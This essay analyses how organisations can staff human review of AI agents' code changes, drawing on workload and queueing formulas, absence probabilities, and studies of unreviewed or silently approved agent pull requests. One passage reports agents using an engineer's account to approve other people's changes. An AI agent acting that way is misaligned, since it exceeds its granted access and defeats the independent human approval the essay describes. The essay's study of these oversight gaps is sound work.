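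A good AI reviewer may even make people worse at finding what it overlooks. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Half believed that a robot had already inspected the boards, and they saw its marks, which covered about 95% of the defects but left out five near the end. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and students working alone found 4.2. Both groups inspected almost the entire surface of the boards, so the researchers suspect that the students working after the robot were looking without paying full attention. An organization couldn't detect this from a log of how long an approver had each file open.

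Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. They didn't test that order, but it would take advantage of people and AI tending to notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo, also an older model, review changes that people had already reviewed. It raised only 10% of the points the human reviewers had made, but about 40% of its additional comments were meaningful. A team wants a second checker whose findings overlap little with the first's. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code could share more of that agent's blind spots, much as Ada and Ben share each other's.

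Somebody also has to act on what the AI finds. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid comments from human reviewers led to a change in the code, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI tools, depending on the tool. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites similar research in which 60–70% of AI comments remained unresolved. Better tools may have narrowed the gap since, but a fault still reaches customers if the AI reports it and everybody ignores it. The approver also needs time to read the AI's comments properly, so an AI reviewer saves less human time than the number of its comments might suggest.

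### Making a second approval more independent

The simplest improvement is for Ada and Ben to read the change separately and write down what they find before comparing notes. This takes some effort on a pull request because anyone can see the existing comments. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that those comments can help a later reviewer find more examples of the same bug, or can narrow their attention to that kind of bug. Separate notes also record who found what, which makes loafing easier to spot.

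If Ada and Ben disagree, they need a way to settle it. English screening centres bring in a third reader or a group. A team with only two people who understand billing has no third person to ask, so the safest rule is to hold the change until both are satisfied.

Reading separately is less useful if both approvers start from the same summary. An agent's description of its own change tells the reader what to expect, much as a nurse does by naming the drug before a colleague checks it. Ada and Ben could instead start from Cleo's request, decide what a correct change would have to do, and read the code before the description. Nobody has measured how much this helps with code, and it will be slower.

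A second approver with different expertise can help more than one who is as skilled as the first. Suppose Ben strongly tends to miss the same faults as Ada, so that together they miss 19.5% of faults. Replacing him with an outside security specialist who misses half of all faults, but independently of Ada, would lower that to 15%. Ben would be the better choice only if the specialist missed more than 65%. Cleo's independence helps very little here because she would miss nearly every fault in a billing change.

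The same two approvers can also look for different things. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% reported giving AI reviewers specific concerns to look for, and one interviewee mentioned security, performance and the known habits of particular colleagues. Ada could likewise concentrate on the tax calculation and Ben on what happens to old invoices, but both should still read the whole change. If they divide it, each part has only one checker and the second approval adds nothing.

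Rotating approvers might keep them from trusting each other too much. Cymek describes a study in which people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, which didn't happen when the colleague was less reliable. Ben could easily do the same after a year of finding nothing wrong with Ada's reviews. There is no direct evidence that rotation fixes the problem. Ada and Ben have nobody to rotate with, but they can take turns reading first.

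## How many approvers the workload requires

An organization can have enough qualified people to satisfy its approval rule and still have too few to read everything. The number it needs at work depends on how much there is to approve and how much time each person can give to it:

people needed at work = (changes per day × minutes per approval × approvals per change) ÷ (minutes a person can review per day × highest safe utilization)

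Utilization is the share of approvers' available reviewing time that they spend on reviews. Suppose a company produces 60 changes a day, each approval takes 20 minutes, and each person has 120 minutes a day for reviewing. If the company wants to keep utilization at or below 80%, each person can spend up to 96 minutes a day on reviews. One approval per change takes 1,200 minutes a day, so the company needs 12.5 people, which rounds up to 13. Two approvals per change would take 25 people.

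Even a team with only three changes a day needs at least enough approvers to meet the quorum. The formula counts only people who are at work, so the organization needs additional approvers to cover absences.

A small team may need more approvers than it has. At Manji's startup, two engineers' accounts approve about 18 agent-opened changes per working day. Under the assumptions above, that workload would need four approvers.

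### Why approvers need spare time

Ten people reviewing for 120 minutes each would supply exactly the 1,200 minutes the hypothetical company needs. They would keep up only if changes arrived evenly and every review took 20 minutes. In practice, an approver with nothing to review in the morning can't save that time for the five changes that arrive after lunch.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly this becomes a problem. In its simplest model, changes arrive at random, review times vary widely and one approver handles them all. The average wait before a review begins is then:

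average wait = minutes per approval × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization)

With 20-minute reviews, the wait is 20 minutes at 50% utilization, 80 minutes at 80%, 180 minutes at 90% and 380 minutes at 95%. At 100% the backlog keeps growing. These waits count only reviewing time, so for someone who reviews two hours a day, 380 minutes is more than three days.

People who share a queue can work closer to their limit because one of them is usually free when a change arrives. In the same model, a change waits about 36 minutes on average when two people work at 80% utilization. It would wait about two minutes with the company's 13 approvers and about 14 minutes with 11. The 80% limit is a planning assumption that suits a large group better than one or two people. The group estimates assume that everyone reviews during the same hours and can approve any change. Waits would be longer if agents submitted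 a batch of changes overnight.

Approvers can also clear a backlog by reading less. Six people could approve all 60 changes every day if they spent 12 minutes on each instead of 20. The queue would stay short, and the shortage of approvers would show up only in the quality of the reviews.

### How long people can review, and how fast

The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues reported reviewing for 6–10 hours a week, or 72–120 minutes a day. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021), which predates coding agents, cites a lower estimate of 10–15% of working hours, or 48–72 minutes of an eight-hour day. Neither figure establishes how much reviewing a person can do well.

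Some developers already seem to be past that point. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 28% said that reviewing affected their other responsibilities at least half the time. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 56% felt more mentally drained by review and 53% had less patience and focus for it. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* similarly say that people become less willing to review well as they spend more of their day reviewing. A manager who doubles everyone's scheduled reviewing hours therefore shouldn't expect to need only half as many approvers.

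The minutes per approval are harder to estimate. They depend on how fast a team can read AI-written code and still notice faults, and good measurements of that are lacking. The size of changes is a rough guide. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the median change at one software company grew from 35 to 61 lines as developers adopted AI. If reading time rises in proportion to length, a review that took 20 minutes would now take about 35.

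The estimate should also include reviews that don't end in approval. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than human-written code. Their own survey suggests that much of the reviewer's work depends on what the requester provides. When a change arrives without a reason, evidence that it works, or someone who will answer for it, the reviewer has to supply what is missing.

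AI tools may reduce review time less than people expect. Newman and colleagues found that 68% of developers thought AI had made their reviews faster, but those who used it for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use AI. Even so, a company should measure the time saved before planning for fewer approvers.

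The table shows how much these uncertainties matter for the company with 60 changes a day.

| Assumption | People for one approval per change | People for two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes per approval, 120 reviewing minutes a day | 13 | 25 |
| 35 minutes per approval | 22 | 44 |
| 60 reviewing minutes a day | 25 | 50 |
| 35 minutes per approval and 60 reviewing minutes a day | 44 | 88 |

### A company whose review load doubled

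The best evidence on what happens when AI output outgrows the supply of reviewers comes from the company that He and colleagues studied. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company roughly reached it in the tenth month.

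By then, the volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as large, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. According to the formula, 3.1 times as many changes require 3.1 times as many approvers, other things being equal, and the company had about half that number.

It made up much of the difference by skipping human review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less likely to include written comments. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half.

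The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if each reviewer had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention and approved the extra changes without reading them closely. That is only an inference, since someone can read a change closely and have nothing to say.

This doesn't seem to have caused an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps some of the reviews the company gave up weren't catching many problems. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and outages, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain.

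Waiting times did get worse. After allowing for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically, so the delay for changes that still needed a person may have been longer.

### Where the 61.4% figure comes from

Several studies of open-source projects use AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted on GitHub. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) says that 61.4% of agents' pull requests received no recorded human review. It cites *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* for this figure, but the figure means something different in that paper.

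*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). Of these, 20,621 (61.4%) had no recorded review by a person or a machine. Another 7,625 had reviews only from agents, so 84% of the pull requests had no recorded human review.

The researchers counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though someone may have approved it silently. About half of the pull requests at the company in the previous example received silent approvals, so the same method would have missed much of the human review there. An open-source maintainer can also read a change and merge it without leaving any other record of the review.

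In projects with both kinds of pull request, people took a recorded part in reviewing 30.1% of the 9,616 written by agents and 30.8% of the 5,574 written by humans, so the 84% doesn't show that people neglect AI-written changes in particular. However, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Someone who tells an agent to fix a failing test has taken part in the review but may not have judged the change.

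These pull requests date mostly from the first seven months of 2025, when the agents were much weaker. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues traced later fixes to merged changes from that period and found at least one within 30 days for 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of humans' changes. In projects with both, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents wrote most of the fixes to their own changes, which gave human approvers more to review.

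### Whether the gap between AI and human changes is closing

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* includes an analysis of a different collection of GitHub projects over a longer period. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward 14%, the rate at which human-written pull requests had held steady.

The improvement looks smaller if the reviewer has to be independent. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined them was the developer who had invoked the agent. For 21.5% of human-written pull requests, it was the author. Agents' changes get independent review more often than human-written ones if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if that developer counts as the author. An organization planning its staffing should count the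 developer as the author, because someone who requests a change can't independently approve it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes testing what developers understand. As background, it analyzes 2,135 open-source code repositories from AI research projects at 224 organizations, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of merged changes without detected AI use. The rate was typically lower for changes with detected AI use, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap did not narrow steadily, measuring about 11 points in October 2025, 1 in December, 18 in February and 8 in June.

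That gap disappears when each repository is weighted by its number of core contributors. The ordinary calculation counts every pull request equally, so a few very busy repositories can dominate the result. The unreviewed AI changes therefore seem to be concentrated in repositories that merge many changes per core contributor. A shortage of reviewers would produce this pattern, but those projects may also care less about review.

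| Study and calculation | AI-written changes with recorded human review | Other changes with recorded human review |
|---|---|---|
| *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, all agent-written pull requests | 16% | – |
| *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, projects with both kinds | 30% | 31% |
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, merged pull requests, early 2026 | approaching 86% | about 86% |
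| Bodkin and colleagues, June 2026, every merged pull request equal | 71% | 79% |
| Bodkin and colleagues, June 2026, weighted by contributors | 78% | 78% |

The studies disagree partly because they cover different periods and projects. Much of the improvement reported in *3100 Opinions* may have happened before October 2025, when the later data from Bodkin and colleagues begin. Bodkin and colleagues could also detect AI use only where it left a trace, which was in about 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026. Many of the changes in the group without a trace probably involved AI too, which would obscure any real difference between the groups.

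They also excluded 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, usually with automation. People reviewed only 20% of these accounts' merged changes in June 2026, or 44% counting only repositories active throughout the study. The accounts' share of all merged changes had risen from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2%.

By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level on changes with detected AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Most of this drop came from changes getting much longer. Comments per reviewed change, calculated from the published totals, fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1, with almost no difference between the two groups.

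If people review AI-written changes about as often as human-written ones, that is poor evidence that an organization has enough approvers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, but the share of all changes that got a human review fell by 21 percentage points.

### Rules that restrict who may approve

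The workload formula treats all approvers as interchangeable, but many organizations restrict who may approve what. On GitHub, a project can name code owners for particular files and require one of them to approve any change to those files. This is a sensible way to make sure the approver is qualified, but it divides one large queue into several small ones.

Suppose 12 of the invented company's 60 daily changes affect the billing program, which only Ada and Ben own. Approving those changes takes 240 minutes a day, which is all the reviewing time they have. Their backlog will keep growing even though the company has 13 approvers and spare time overall. With a third owner, approvals would take 67% of the owners' reviewing time. With only two owners, it also matters who requests the changes. If Ada requests eight of the 12, Ben has to approve all eight, which would take 160 minutes when he has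 only 120.

Small groups also waste capacity because each group's number of owners has to be rounded up to a whole person. If the company divides its software into five areas with 12 changes each, every area needs three owners and the total rises from 13 to 15. With ten areas of six changes each, every area needs two owners and the total is 20, unless some people can cover more than one area. A change that touches files in two areas may also need two approvals, one from an owner of each area.

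Requiring seniority can create the same bottleneck. In March 2026, the press reported that Amazon was requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denied. If the invented company adopted such a rule for half of its changes, it would need seven senior approvers. If it had only four, they would have 480 minutes a day for 600 minutes of work, and hiring junior developers would make the queue longer.

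Senior people can become a bottleneck even when no formal rule requires their approval. He et al. cite research in which the extra output from AI concentrated maintenance work on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. An organization should run the calculation separately for each group of people who can approve a given kind of change, because the company-wide total can look sufficient while one group is overwhelmed.

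### Approval fatigue

People who approve a long series of similar changes may start to approve them by habit. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this in the AIDev data. They compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests.

Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Between people's earliest and latest reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The median time from when a pull request was opened to a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because changes spent longer in the queue. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

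Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than justified trust does, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the agents received updates during those months. The higher rate of later fixes for agents' changes is a reason to doubt that the trust was fully justified, but it is an average for the period and doesn't show whether the code was improving.

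*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds the same rise in approvals in the same data, so it adds little independent support. It also looks for fatigue in the wording of comments, which is difficult because the median comment on a line of code was only 11 words long and reviewers differ a lot in what they write about.

In an older study, Paul and colleagues compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, with 374 that missed one. Reviewers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch the defect. The researchers suggest that these reviewers may have become less careful, had less time for each review, or lacked the special skills needed to find security defects.

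The study counted all the reviews a person had ever done, so someone with 2,000 past reviews might have had a light week. The result supports watching reviewers for fatigue, but it doesn't give a safe number of reviews per day at which to cap their workload.

Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers caught more when they had done a larger share of the earlier reviews of the same file. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent-written changes, but rotation could reduce their familiarity with the code.

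## Keeping enough approvers available through absences

The workload formula gives the number of approvers who have to be at work, but everyone on a roster is sometimes away. In the invented billing team, the quorum is two when Ada or Ben makes a request, so the change has to wait whenever either of them is away. How many spare approvers a team needs depends on how often each person is absent and how often absences coincide.

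### The k-of-n calculation

Engineers face the same problem with machines that have n parts and need at least k of them to work. *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a NASA guide by Adams, gives the example of a military planner who has eight helicopters and needs six for a rescue. If each helicopter has an 80% chance of working, the chance that at least six will work is 79.7%.

For approvals, n is the roster, k is the quorum and p is the chance that any one person is available on a given day:

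chance that at least k of n people are available = the sum, for every i from k to n, of [n! ÷ (i! × (n − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Each term in the sum is the chance that exactly i people are available. The part in square brackets is the number of ways to pick i people from n, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The rest is the chance of each combination.

Suppose each person is available on 85% of 250 working days a year and misses the other 37 or 38 because of holidays, illness, training and travel. With a roster of three, the chance that all three are available on a given day is 61.4%. Exactly two can be available in three ways, each with a chance of 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 10.8%, which adds 32.5%. The chance that at least two are available is therefore 93.9%.

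| Roster | Days with at least two people available | Working days lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.3% | 69 |
| 3 | 93.9% | 15 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 3 |
| 5 | 99.8% | fewer than 1 |

The third person saves 54 working days a year and the fourth saves 12. The fifth saves between two and three, which would rarely justify the cost of keeping another person qualified.

On a lost day, no qualified person can get a colleague's proper approval for a billing change. This often does little harm because the change can wait until the next day. With a roster of two, one person is still at work on 64 of the 69 lost days and can approve Cleo's requests. If Cleo made all the requests, the team would lose only about six days a year.

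Lost days also tend to be consecutive, which the formula doesn't account for. If Ben takes two weeks off and Ada requests three changes a day, 30 changes will be waiting when he returns. He will then be under pressure to approve them quickly.

The same formula works when the workload requires more people than the quorum does. The company with 60 changes a day needed 13 approvers at work. A roster of 16, which is 13 divided by 0.85 and rounded up, would supply at least 13 on only 79% of days. A roster of 17 would do so on 90% of days and a roster of 18 on 96%. Missing this target is less serious than missing the quorum, because 12 approvers can still handle the day's changes at 83% utilization, with somewhat longer waits.

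### When absences coincide

Adams points out that the formula requires independent trials and doesn't address common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts at once. A sandstorm that grounds one helicopter will probably ground the other seven. Many things can also take several approvers away at once. Parents take leave during the same school holidays, flu spreads through an office, and a whole team may fly to the same conference.

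A serious fault can also occupy everyone who understands the system. In Google's *Being On-Call*, a guide for engineers who keep its services running, the average incident takes six hours of work, including finding the cause, repairing the damage and writing a report. A billing incident that needed both Ada and Ben could therefore occupy the entire roster for most of a working day.

To see how much a shared cause of absence matters, suppose each person still misses 15% of days, but everyone misses the same five days for an annual team retreat. On the other 245 days, each person is available 86.7% of the time, independently of the others.

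| Roster | Days lost if all absences are independent | Days lost if five are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 66 |
| 3 | 15 | 17 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | 5 |

A roster of any size would lose at least five days. A roster of four would lose more than twice as many days as the simple formula predicts, and adding a fifth person would save less than two days. Moving one approver's retreat to another week would help more, if the others could spare that person then.

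The roster of two does slightly better with shared absences. It has no spare person, so it loses a day whenever either person is away, and fewer days in total if they are away together. Ada and Ben should therefore take their holidays at the same time, if the company can do without billing changes in those weeks and somebody else can handle emergencies.

A team of three should stagger its holidays instead. If 25 of each person's missed days are holidays and no two people take them at the same time, the team loses about 10 days a year instead of 15. Most of the remaining losses happen when someone falls ill while a colleague is on holiday. The only drawback is that people have less freedom in choosing dates.

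Spreading approvers across different places protects against local causes of absence, such as flu in one office, but it can make a wider disruption worse. In March 2020, the organization IANA was preparing for a ceremony to use a master key that helps computers check that internet addresses are genuine. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that each ceremony normally produces three months of cryptographic signatures and involves a diverse group of outside experts. The pandemic prevented many of them from travelling. Davies (2020), writing for IANA in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, said it wasn't confident of meeting its normal quorums.

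The ceremony went ahead in April with minimal staff in the room. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), staff stood in for four of the outside experts, who had sent in their safe-deposit box keys. The objectives listed in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) covered nine months of signing, which reduced the need to gather people again soon.

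Dispersing the roles had made it harder for the key holders to collude, but in slides from that June, IANA (2020) called the dispersal "basically your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat". Using staff as stand-ins solved the attendance problem but reduced independence, because staff now held keys that outsiders were supposed to control. An organization that lets a manager approve on behalf of absent colleagues also loses some independence, and it should at least record that it did this.

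### The IACR election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for people who study encryption, had to throw out an election in 2025 because one person lost a key. Members voted through Helios, an electronic system that encrypts ballots. Three election committee members served as trustees, and each held one of the three keys needed to decrypt the result. All three trustees had to take part so that no two of them could secretly read the votes or fix the outcome.

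After a month of voting for seven posts (the count in heise online's *WTF*), two of the three IACR trustees supplied their shares of the decryption. The third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key, so nobody could read the result, not even the society's own experts. IACR (2025) called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The society voided the election and began a new one on 21 November, with the same candidates and a deadline of 20 December.

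Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla took his place. IACR also said it would write down a procedure for trustees to follow and change the rule so that any two of the three keys would be enough.

If, for illustration, each trustee independently had a 2% chance of losing a key, the original rule would spoil 5.9% of elections and the new one about 0.1%. But the new rule lets two trustees collude, as readers pointed out in comments on security expert Bruce Schneier's post *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). One reader proposed having five trustees and requiring any three. At the same 2% risk, this would fail in fewer than one election in 10,000 and would still take three people to abuse. However, it needs two more trustees, and each has to look after a key properly.

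The election is a harsher case than most absences because a lost key is gone for good, whereas Ben comes back from his holiday. The IACR also had no way to override the requirement, so everyone found out that a trustee was missing. On GitHub, an administrator can often merge a change without the required approvals, and a busy company might do so every time Ben is away.

### Collusion and absence

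The election's new rule relies on mathematics from Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*, which showed how to split a secret into n pieces so that any k of them reveal it but k − 1 reveal nothing. The paper gives the example of a company that signs its checks digitally. Giving every executive the company's key makes signing convenient but easy to misuse, while requiring all of them to sign every check makes misuse hard but signing inconvenient. As a compromise, the company can require any three executives to sign, so a dishonest one would need two accomplices.

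Shamir suggests setting the roster size n to 2k − 1, where k is the quorum. A quorum of two then needs a roster of three, which can withstand one loss or one traitor, and a quorum of three needs a roster of five, which can withstand two. The table applies this rule to approvers who are each available on 85% of days.

| Quorum and roster | Working days lost per year | People who must collude | Groups of that size |
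|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 of 5 | fewer than 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 of 3 | 96 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Raising the quorum from two to three would increase the days lost by a team of three from 15 to 96. That is more than a third of the working year, and people would soon look for ways around the rule. With the same increase, a team of five would lose about six days. An organization that wants three qualified people involved in each change should therefore expand its roster before raising the quorum.

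Adding spare people also weakens security. When a roster grows from three to five and the quorum stays at two, the number of pairs who could collude rises from three to ten, and an intruder has more accounts to steal. For a billing program, the added risk is probably worth accepting in exchange for 14 or 15 more working days, but it may not be for code that handles encryption keys.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a system that protects sensitive operations, such as access to backups, by requiring approval from several people. AWS's *Create an approval team* sets a minimum of three approvers and two approvals per operation. It also recommends requiring fewer approvals than there are approvers, which leaves at least one spare. These rules don't require approvers to understand the operation, so a team of three in which only two people understood it would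 meet the minimum but have no qualified spare.

### Cover around the clock

The calculations so far assume that approvals happen during working hours. Google's guide works out how many engineers it takes to have someone ready at any hour. Its site reliability engineers, who look after services such as Gmail, should spend at least half their time on engineering projects and at most a quarter on call. Two people are on call at once, a primary and a secondary. The minimum for a single site is therefore:

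2 people on call ÷ 25% of each person's time = 8 engineers

With week-long shifts, each of the eight is on call for one week in four. Google prefers to split larger services between two sites in different time zones, with at least six engineers at each, because night shifts harm people's health and each site can cover the other's night. If each site covers 12 hours a day, four engineers per site would keep everyone's share of the hours at 25%, so six leaves some margin. Google also wants each team to have a "critical mass".

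These figures don't allow for anyone dropping out of the rotation. If one of the eight takes a long leave, the other seven are on call 29% of the time. Google's *On-Call*, a later guide, adds one engineer per site to cover such leave, which raises its bare minimum from eight to nine at a single site, or from five to six at each of two sites.

The cap on each person's time is a good idea for approvers too, because people who have to be ready to review every night will get tired and miss faults. The assumption of two people fits approvers less well. On some Google teams, the secondary answers calls that the primary misses, so one responder is enough. An approval quorum needs both people, so if the primary asks an agent for an emergency fix at night, the secondary has to be awake to approve it.

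Suppose each person answers a night call 95% of the time. With two people on call, at least one will answer 99.8% of the time, but both will answer only 90% of the time. Adding a third person would raise the chance that at least two answer to 99.3%, but under the 25% limit, a single site would need 12 engineers instead of eight, all qualified for the same part of the system.

Google also lets related teams act as each other's secondary, so they don't have to staff a separate rotation. A neighbouring team can respond to an alarm and call for help, but it can't properly approve a billing change unless its members know the billing program. Organizations can therefore share approvers this way only if they have trained people across teams.

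Few approvals are that urgent. Google's later guide suggests a response within 5 minutes for a network outage that costs revenue and 30 minutes for a stuck batch of customer orders. Failed backups for a service that hasn't launched can wait until working hours. A new billing feature can wait too, as can most changes that agents submit overnight.

Even in an emergency, engineers often don't need new code. Google advises them to undo a recent faulty change first, then write a proper fix. Returning to a version that people have already approved takes less judgement than checking an agent's new code. A company could let one on-call engineer undo changes at night and hold new code until two qualified people are at work. However, undoing a change doesn't repair data it has corrupted, and some changes can't be undone at all. For those cases, the company still needs a way to reach a second qualified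 person.

Having two sites can help with ordinary approvals if the requester is willing to wait. Suppose an organization has two approvers in London and two in California. If every request needs approval from a colleague in the same office, each site has a roster of two and loses 69 days a year. If Londoners can leave their requests for California to approve later the same day, the four work as one roster and lose about three days. The conversation is slower, though, because a question from California may not get an answer until the next morning.

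Google also limits the size of its rosters so that every engineer is on call at least once or twice a quarter and nobody loses touch with the system. With two people on call each week, a quarter has 26 turns, enough for 26 engineers to have one each or 13 to have two. Approvers who are on the roster only to cover absences also lose touch if they rarely see a change.

### Required absences in banking

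Banks also use absences to expose fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), reissued with minor changes in October 2025, tells banks to keep employees in sensitive jobs, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, because most frauds need the wrongdoer's continual presence to stay hidden. The California Department of Business Oversight's letter *Two-Week Absence Policy* (1985) explains that an embezzler has to be there to manipulate records and answer customers' questions. No state law required the two weeks, but the department considered them safe and sound practice.

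The conditions of the holiday matter more than its length, because without them a trader could keep a fraud going while away. The Federal Reserve wants the absence to last until all pending transactions have cleared, and another employee must cover the daily work. The bank must also cut off remote access, and colleagues may not carry out the absent person's instructions.

The same test would reveal an honest dependence on one person. Suppose Ada goes away for two weeks and Ben has to handle her share of the billing work. If he keeps finding changes he can't judge, he isn't qualified for those parts of the program, even if the roster lists him as qualified. Leaving Ada's work in the queue until she returns would hide this. With only two people on the roster, the team also needs someone like Cleo to make requests while Ada is away, because nobody will be available to approve Ben's.

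Agents make it harder to be properly absent. Ada's nightly automation keeps submitting changes under her name while she is on holiday, and an agent with access to her account might even approve other people's changes, as agents did at Manji's startup. During a required absence, the organization should suspend the person's automations and their agents' credentials as well as their own login. If something important stops working, the team has found another undocumented dependence on Ada.

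The Federal Reserve gives no figures on how much fraud these absences expose, and nobody seems to have tried them on code approvers. They would be easy to try, since the two weeks can come out of ordinary holiday. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes a quicker but narrower check, in which administrators can send a test request to see which approvers are active and reachable. AWS recommends doing this every 90 days. The test would catch an approver who had changed jobs or stopped answering, but someone who no longer understood the system could still pass.

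Small banks may rotate people between assignments continuously instead of requiring a two-week absence. Any bank can make exceptions, but managers have to document them and tell the internal auditors. A software team that can't spare an approver for two weeks should do the same, and it shouldn't count colleagues as cover until they have done the approver's work without the approver.

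## Measuring who understands the system

The staffing calculations assume that everyone on the roster is qualified. An organization can check this by looking at records of who has worked on the code or by testing people directly. The records already exist and take little effort to analyse, but they are a less reliable guide to who understands the code when AI writes it.

### The truck-factor algorithm

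Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, showed how to estimate a project's truck factor, or bus factor, from its history of saved changes. Their algorithm first finds the experts on each file by giving every developer a score:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number other people have made. A developer counts as an expert if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

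Suppose Ada created the billing program's tax file and has changed it ten times, and Ben has changed it five times. Ada scores 5.46 and Ben scores 3.34, which is 61% of her score, so only Ada is an expert. If Ada made no more changes, Ben would become an expert with his ninth change in total.

The algorithm then imagines people leaving:

1. Count the files that still have at least one expert.
2. If fewer than half do, stop.
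3. Otherwise, remove the person who is an expert on the most files, add one to the truck factor and return to the first step.

Imagine that the company's whole system has ten files and that a fourth developer, Dan, looks after logins.

| Files | Experts according to the scores |
|---|---|
| 1–3 (taxes and prices) | Ada |
| 4–5 (invoices) | Ada, Ben |
| 6–7 (payments) | Ben |
| 8–9 (website) | Cleo |
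| 10 (logins) | Dan |

Ada is an expert on five files, more than anyone else, so the algorithm removes her first. Files 1–3 now have no expert, but the other seven do. The algorithm then removes Ben, an expert on four files, which leaves only files 8–10 with an expert. That is fewer than half of the files, so the algorithm stops with a truck factor of two.

Only the invoice files have two experts, so they are the only files where one expert can approve another's changes. The list of experts per file is therefore more useful than the truck factor for staffing approvals.

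### How developers judged the estimates

Avelino and colleagues ran the algorithm on 133 popular GitHub projects. About 65% had a truck factor of one or two, while Linux, with its thousands of developers, had 57. The result can depend heavily on which files the algorithm counts. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, scored 250 with its thousands of contributed installation recipes and 2 without them.

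To check the results, the researchers posted questions on the projects' public pages and got answers about 67 systems. They dropped five where no leading contributor had replied. After leaving out unclear answers, they found that developers of 84% of the systems agreed at least partly that the algorithm had found the main developers. Developers of only 53% of the systems agreed at least partly that the project would be in trouble if those people left.

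Most of those who disagreed said somebody else could take over. That is plausible for a popular open-source project, but a company's billing program has no volunteers to step in. The question also couldn't show whether an estimate was too high, because a project that would suffer from losing four people might suffer just as much from losing two.

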